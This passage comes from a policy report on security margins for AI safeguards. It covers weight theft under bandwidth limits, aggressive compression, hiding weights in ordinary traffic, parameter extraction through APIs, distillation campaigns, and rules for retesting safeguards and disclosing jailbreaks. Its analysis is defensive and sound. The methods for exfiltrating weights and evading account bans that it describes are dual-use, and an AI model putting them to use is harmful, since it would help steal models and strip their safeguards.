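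| 5 | The most capable state agencies on their top-priority operations |

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The team sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and the experts judged how feasible each attack method would be for each group. The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

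A security level sets how difficult an attack must be by specifying which attackers should fail, but it doesn't show how much an attack would have to improve to succeed. Strengthening one defence may also not improve security, because the attacker can choose the easiest of the 38 methods. For example, doubling the number of guards at the door won't stop an attacker from bribing an engineer.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level. It describes protection that could "plausibly" stop state attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Published attacks are a poor guide to what such attackers can do. The draft covers buildings, staff, suppliers and computers, and lists open questions about each.

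### Limiting how much data can leave

Theft over a network is easier to bound, because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre over the network, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes that way. This holds even for methods of breaking in that nobody has invented yet, but it doesn't cover someone who walks out with a disk.

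The time a theft takes is at least

days = size of the weights / (compression × daily limit)

With 1 terabyte of weights and a limit of 10 gigabytes of outbound data a day, the theft takes 100 days. If the thief can compress the weights tenfold, it takes 10 days. A security team that needs 30 days to notice an intruder would then have to lower the limit to about 3.3 gigabytes a day.

The calculation depends on how far a thief can compress the weights. Developers seldom compress a model more than fourfold, because it still has to run quickly. A thief can compress it further, accepting slow decompression and retraining the model to recover lost performance. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) on a model with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters. They compressed the model 14-fold, to 1.15 bits per parameter, and retrained it on a billion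 tokens. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 28-fold compression, it scored 48.4%.

At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, that retraining costs about $30. Retraining a model with a terabyte of 16-bit weights, or 500 billion parameters, on the same billion tokens would cost about $10,000. It is unknown whether a billion tokens would be enough for a model that large, but the thief could afford to use many more. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4.

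The evidence on larger models is mixed. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might compress 160-fold, but they checked only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't test whether the model still worked. In a full test on a seven-billion-parameter model, sevenfold compression lowered the score from 70.5% to 61.2%. That model had only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, which may explain the bigger loss.

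| Compression | Time to steal 1 terabyte at 10 gigabytes a day | Daily limit that makes it take 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 33 gigabytes |
| 10-fold | 10 days | 3.3 gigabytes |
| 14-fold, tested on a small model | 7 days | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 160-fold, untested | 15 hours | 0.2 gigabytes |

These figures assume 16-bit weights. If the developer already stores the weights in a compressed form, the thief has less left to gain.

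A developer who plans for tenfold compression and applies the earlier jump allowance of 8 would set the limit at about 0.4 gigabytes a day. That wouldn't cover the 160-fold figure, because it is four doublings beyond tenfold and the allowance covers only three. But the developer can lower the limit as soon as somebody reports a better method, so the margin only has to last until then.

The limit also restricts honest users. Brown and colleagues assume an average user receives ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes, a day. At that rate, 10 gigabytes is enough for about 330,000 people and 0.4 gigabytes for about 14,000. A service with 100 million daily users sends 3 terabytes of text a day, three times the size of the weights in the example.

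Compressing the text helps, because text compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests placing a less capable model between users and the most capable one. The weaker model would send the stronger one questions that need only very short answers, then write the full reply itself. Very little data would then have to leave the servers that hold the stronger model's weights.

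### Hiding the weights in ordinary traffic

Brown and colleagues also calculate how long a theft would take from a popular service with no strict limit. The thief controls 200,000 user accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of what the service sends them. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. Their assumptions give these times:

| What each account receives in a day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
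|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

A service that offers video therefore gives a thief far more room to hide data than one that offers only text. Brown and colleagues suggest running the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce speech and video, and limiting the data that passes between them.

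They assume that the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day. With text alone, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is then about 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. Under the same assumption, a 30-day delay may achieve little, because the developer would notice the theft in that time only 3% of the time. The daily chance would have to be 9.5% for the developer to notice it within 30 days 95% of the time. Nobody has measured the real daily chance of noticing a careful intruder, so a developer can calculate a margin for how long the theft takes but can only guess whether anyone will notice in time.

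Changing the weights themselves has helped less than limiting the traffic. Brown and colleagues tested three such defences:

- Extra training made a small model 3% to 10% harder to compress, which is at most about a seventh of a doubling.
- Regularly rewriting the weights in equivalent forms is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen on different days. A thief can convert the pieces back to a standard form, and in a test on one layer this took little computing. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder.
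- A hidden mark in the weights records when and where each copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning, but the team didn't test deliberate removal.

The team considers the mark the most attractive of the three because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It can help the developer find out which data centre the weights were stolen from and fix the weakness there, but it can't prevent the theft or recover the weights. RAND reported in 2024 that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked permanently.

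Limits on outgoing data also can't protect the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation.

### Calculating a layer from the answers

Parameter extraction doesn't require breaking in. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover exact parameters from language models in commercial use. They recovered the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

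scores = *W* × internal numbers

The matrix *W* has one row for each token and one column for each internal number. A model may have 100,000 tokens but only a few thousand internal numbers, so its lists of scores can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. Once an attacker has collected as many lists as there are internal numbers, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens is the width of the layer. The attacker can also use these lists to recover *W*, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

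The team tested the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and estimated some costs without carrying out the full attack.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final layer holds about 2% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model and about 0.4% in a 65-billion-parameter one. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

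The attack relied on two features of the developers' services. One let users make chosen tokens more or less likely, and the other showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The attack cost a tenth as much with both features as with only one, so forbidding users to combine them added 3.3 doublings to its cost. Removing the first feature would have stopped every version of the attack in the paper, but some customers had good reasons to use it. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

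### Whole networks, but only small ones

Cryptographers have recovered complete networks, though none close to the size of a commercial language model. Most of this work concerns networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The slope of the network's output changes wherever a neuron switches between the two. An attacker can choose inputs to find these points, work out a neuron's weights from the change in slope, and repeat this layer by layer. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2020 that this works for any number of layers.

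These attacks assumed that the attacker knew the number and size of the layers. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the assumption by trying one layer size after another, since wrong guesses leave recognisable traces. On one small network this raised the time from 40 to 59 seconds, so keeping the design secret lengthened the attack by only about half. The largest network they report recovering, which has about 55,000 parameters and recognises handwritten digits, took about eight million queries and 44 minutes.

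Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, studied small image models built as transformers, the kind of network behind language models. They recovered much of the structure of a layer from 8,193 queries and fitted the rest with further queries. When they put the copied layer into the original model, the model gave the same answer as before more than 92% of the time.

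*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) describes an attack that recovered a complete transformer block with just over a million parameters. A language model consists of many such blocks in sequence. The attack took less than half a query per parameter, which was possible because each answer contained 256 numbers. It also worked when the block used the low-precision arithmetic that commercial models use, but the copy was less exact.

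All these results apply only to small networks. Zheng and colleagues tested only artificial blocks, and both transformer attacks require direct access to the part under attack, which an ordinary user of a hosted model doesn't have.

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues listed five reasons why earlier attacks that extract whole networks didn't work on commercial language models. Three were that the models don't use ReLU neurons, contain components such as attention, and give answers of limited precision. Researchers have since overcome all three in small networks. The other two remain: the models are vastly larger, and users can send them only words, not arbitrary numbers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which analyses a simplified setting, says its results have no immediate implications.

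Defences against these attacks have a poor record. Rounding the answers or adding noise greatly reduced what Hasan and Vassilev could recover, until they adjusted the attack and got nearly everything back. Another defence trains the network to resist extraction. Its designers called it the first defence against such attacks, but *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats it.

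Regardless of these defences, an attacker can't recover more information from a model's answers than the answers contain, which sets a minimum on how much output they must collect. If a terabyte of weights compresses tenfold, the attacker needs at least 100 gigabytes of information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 48 billion tokens, which would cost $480,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A real attack would need far more, because most words in an answer are easy to predict and so carry little information. But the minimum falls if compression improves or the service returns probabilities as well as words, and it applies only to someone who wants the weights themselves.

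### Training a copy on the answers

An attacker who wants the model's abilities can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but American developers' terms of use forbid customers from building competing models this way.

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It accuses them of collecting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

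According to the agencies, the companies hid the requests' origin by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and proxies. The companies also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switched to another route when a developer blocked one.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. Two days after the advisory, Stan (2026) noted in *China rejects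 the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had answered its specific claims.

Some of the advisory's claims need correcting. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. These errors don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had supported with their own reports in February.

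According to Lawfare's account of those reports, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. At the $10 per account assumed earlier for jailbreaks, the accounts would have cost $240,000. If Anthropic had banned each account ten times sooner, the same campaigns would have needed 240,000 accounts, costing $2.4 million. That is 3.3 doublings more, but still little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The answers are also cheap, since a billion tokens at $10 per million cost $10,000.

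Distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the American originals, according to an April 2026 White House memo reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The memo also warns that the people who make these copies can leave out the original's safeguards. If they then publish the weights, anyone can use the copied abilities, and the original developer can't cut them off by banning their accounts.

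The agencies recommend three defences. Developers should watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They should subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. They should also share information with each other, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each one.

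Nobody seems to have measured how much any of these defences adds to a distiller's costs. Altered answers could waste a lot of training, but the advisory reports that distillers already test for such tampering. Honest customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing why. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports the White House memo's argument that companies relying on distillation may not keep up as detection improves. That is a forecast, and five months later the advisory described the campaigns as ongoing.

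It is hard to see how a developer could build a margin against distillation. A classifier can look for questions about weapons, but a distiller asks for ordinary code, essays and reasoning, and any answer good enough for a customer is also good enough to train on. Google reported one campaign of only 100,000 queries, a number that a business customer might easily send. That leaves the developer to find distillers' accounts sooner, close them and warn other companies. The distiller keeps any answers collected before an account is closed.

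## Setting standards, retesting and retiring safeguards

A safeguard's security margin starts shrinking on the day of release, so someone has to keep measuring it and decide when to replace the safeguard. In cryptography, standards agencies do much of this in public and years in advance. AI developers mostly decide for themselves, and outsiders can rarely check the result.

### Minimum strengths with end dates

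NIST sets a minimum security strength for US federal agencies, currently 112 bits, and announces long in advance when it will rise. The NIST draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) explains the labels the agency gives each algorithm and key length. Agencies can use anything labelled *acceptable*. They can also use anything *deprecated*, but must judge the risk themselves. They can't use anything *disallowed* to protect new data, but may keep it for *legacy use*, which means reading or checking data that is already protected. By default, their software should treat that data as no safer than unprotected data.

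The 80-bit level has already gone through this process. *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), a copy of the agency's table from that time, shows it as deprecated from 2011 and disallowed from 2014. The same table gave 2030 as the last year for 112 bits, so users have had at least 18 years' notice.

NIST also retires algorithms while they still have some margin. By Lenstra's formula, 80-bit keys were adequate until 2018 and 112-bit keys will be adequate until 2066. NIST disallowed 80-bit keys nearly three doublings of attackers' computing power before they became inadequate, and 112-bit keys will still have about 23 doublings left at the end of 2030. Early retirement makes sense because agencies take years to replace an algorithm, and some of what they encrypt in its last year of use must stay secret for much longer.

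NIST can change the dates. It had planned to require 128 bits of security from 1 January 2031. The draft keeps that date for ciphers and hash functions, but only deprecates 112 bits for the older methods of signing and agreeing on keys, so that agencies can move straight to quantum-resistant methods instead of switching twice. The older signature methods are disallowed at every strength after 2035, according to a table of NIST's plans from NAESB, a North American energy standards body. If attacks on the 112-bit level become viable sooner, Barker and Roginsky would require 128 bits in the meantime. NIST took public comments on the draft for six weeks and asked whether one of the retirement dates was too great a burden.

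Agencies in different countries choose different minimums. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists 112 bits for NIST and 128 for the French and German agencies, a difference of 16 doublings. Because the agencies all use the same unit, anyone can see how far apart their minimums are.

Retirement dates only work if people can replace what has expired. Barker and Roginsky therefore encourage "cryptographic agility", which means building systems whose owners can swap one algorithm for another. The developer of a hosted model can already do this by installing a new classifier without its users changing anything, but an open-weight developer can't. Something like legacy use would be sensible for old watermarks, with a detector that still recognises them but warns that a match is now weaker evidence.

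### The safety margin in the EU's Code

The nearest thing to an official security margin for AI is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three things:

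- the sources of risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, which may have failed to bring out everything the model can do
- the safeguards, which people may circumvent or disable.

The third item covers progress in attacks, so a company that allows only for more capable models hasn't met the requirement. But the Code doesn't specify a unit or minimum size for the margin, or a rate of progress to assume. It also accepts risk estimates in words, such as "moderate".

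If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must improve its safeguards and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary before going ahead. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report describing the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A company could use those conditions to name an attack cost at which it will act.

The Code's retesting rule has a gap. Companies must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but not if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. Attacks on an unchanged model can still get easier, which uses up its security margin. A separate rule requires an update whenever a company has reason to think its justification has been seriously undermined, but a company that doesn't retest may never find such a reason.

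The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs asked for regular revisions, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. At the average rate at which AI gets cheaper, its price halves more than seven times in two years, so any fixed attack cost in the Code would need a faster revision process.

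### GovAI's proposed standard

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that the rules leave companies considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. It recommends that companies report how well their safeguards withstand misuse and name a response to each capability threshold.

Companies usually sort models into broad capability tiers and give each tier a set of safeguards. But one model may help a would-be attacker far more than another in the same tier. Under GovAI's June proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, companies would therefore specify how requirements rise within a tier. The increase may be small. In the earlier biology example, if a new model in the same tier doubled the expected harm without safeguards, the minimum time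 a universal jailbreak must take would rise from 11 months to a little over 12.

The proposal would also have companies separately assess each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Attackers will choose the platform with the weakest safeguards, so the margin matters most there. Companies would also report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. Eventually, evaluators could combine the results into "safeguard levels" that show which attackers a deployment can withstand, much as RAND's security levels do for model weights. The proposal is only a starting point, since current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and leave out many others, such as access controls and monitoring. NTI, which runs a working group on comparable biological evaluations with Concordia AI, adds (2026) that no such evaluation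 measures biological risk directly.

Some regular retesting has begun. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Most results stayed flat between 6 October and 5 November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A company's launch figures can therefore be wrong within months. However, these runs track refusals, and a model could become much easier to attack without any change in how it answers ordinary prompts.

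### Margins in companies' own frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies and finds nine common elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and the timing of tests. The nine don't include an allowance for attacks getting cheaper. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires "robust and effective safeguards" for a model that could help novices make known biological weapons, but the passage doesn't mention an attacker's budget or how long the safeguards must last.

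Some companies allow for errors in measuring capability. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction but not the critical level above it, and added precautionary safeguards anyway. Anthropic likewise added protections to Mythos 5 after concluding that the model fell short of its higher biological threshold. But these thresholds are based on capability, so a way to jailbreak either model at a tenth of the price would not push it over the higher one.

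Even capability thresholds are seldom quantitative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, at 10% for quantitative thresholds. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for earlier triggers based on data that a company can collect. Companies can collect data on attack cost, so it could be used for such triggers.

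### A procedure for retesting

A developer of a hosted model could use the following procedure. Its figures come from the earlier biology case, in which attackers can spend $30,000, attack costs halve every 3.2 months and the jump allowance is 8.

1. Fix the required cost at $30,000 and publish the reasons. Change it only if the estimates of harm or of attackers' budgets change, and never because the safeguard has become hard to maintain.
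2. Measure the attack cost before release, then every two months and after every new attack that might apply.
3. Divide the attack cost by the required cost, and follow a table of responses chosen before release.

| Remaining margin | Cost of the best attack | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold or more | $450,000 or more | Wait for the next test |
| 8- to 15-fold | $240,000 to $450,000 | Patch within a month |
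| 1.2- to 8-fold | $37,000 to $240,000 | Patch, and meanwhile give only vetted users help with dangerous subjects |
| Less than 1.2-fold | Less than $37,000 | Withdraw the model until a repair passes its test |

The limits follow from the margin formula. The service life is three months (two between tests and one for repairs), which requires a 15-fold margin. Below 8-fold, a sudden discovery as large as the jump allowance would bring the cost under $30,000. Below 1.2-fold, steady progress alone would bring it under $30,000 within the month that repairs take. Test results also expire, so a developer who misses a test should start patching as if the margin had fallen below 15-fold.

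Suppose the best attack costs $480,000 at release, a 16-fold margin. Six weeks later, before the first scheduled retest, a researcher reports an attack that costs $120,000. The margin is now 4-fold, a loss of two doublings. Steady progress explains only about half of one doubling.

The developer restricts access and starts on a patch. The restrictions guard against a second discovery during the repair, which could cut the cost of the best attack eightfold, to $15,000. Steady progress alone would bring it down only to about $97,000. Once the patch is ready, testers should try to adapt the reported attack to it, because a patch may block only one version. The developer can lift the restrictions when the best attack costs $240,000 again, but has to keep strengthening the safeguards until the best attack costs $450,000.

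Showing that a margin has held takes much more testing than showing that it has shrunk, which takes only one working attack. Proving by random search every two months that an attack still costs at least $450,000 would take about $8 million of failed attempts a year. A developer might instead do one large search before release and use later tests mainly to adapt attacks that have appeared since. Most attack costs that testers have published for hosted models would fall in the bottom row, so many developers would have to build a margin before they could maintain one.

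Developers should choose the responses in advance because restricting a popular model is expensive, and people under pressure easily find reasons to wait. Governments have the same problem. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, US officials improvised when doubts arose about Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*.

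### Hearing about new attacks

In the example, the developer learned of the $120,000 attack because a researcher reported it. Without the report, the developer would have continued to believe in a margin four times too large. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that such reports often fail to get through. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

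OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but they require researchers to sign agreements not to publish without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether researchers are allowed to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves and have reason to play down the severe ones. They may also prefer not to record known risks, because such records could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

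Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without a confidentiality agreement. Participants can share their findings with other affected companies, and can publish them once they have agreed on the timing.

In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules, share data on jailbreaks, and limit confidentiality to harmful details and to the time needed for a fix. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, alert every affected company and the relevant governments at once, and allow publication after a reasonable period. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. An open-source tool called FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, already sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, though companies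 don't have to respond.

The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's developer takes to fix jailbreaks, which is one input to a hosted model's service life. If it also recorded the cost and date of each attack, researchers would have some of the data they now lack for estimating halving times.

The EU Code gives independent evaluators who test a company's model under the Code a right to publish their findings. The company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. This right doesn't cover a researcher who finds a jailbreak using an ordinary account.

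### Whether published thresholds help attackers

Publishing a table of responses would show attackers roughly how much they need to spend. If they learned that a model's margin had fallen to 4-fold, they would also know which model to attack and that they should do it before the patch.

Cryptographers publish this sort of information anyway. They announce minimum strengths, end dates and the best known attacks, and they design systems assuming the attacker knows everything except the key. An attacker who learns that NIST will retire the 112-bit level still has to do 2^112 operations to break it. Publishing gives users time to switch and lets critics object if the minimum is too low.

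This reply works for required costs, test dates and planned responses, which don't help anyone find a jailbreak. It is weaker for safeguard designs, because a classifier has no key and some of its strength may come from attackers not knowing how it works, as some of MELON's did. Working attacks need even more care, since anyone can reuse a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

The Code lets companies omit from their public summaries anything that would undermine their safeguards. A company could use this to hide the size of its margin indefinitely, but secrecy is hard to justify once a patch is in place. A developer whose margin has shrunk could tell regulators and other affected companies immediately, then publish the old and new attack costs after the patch. Anthropic did something similar when it told HAWK's designers about its attack before it told the public.
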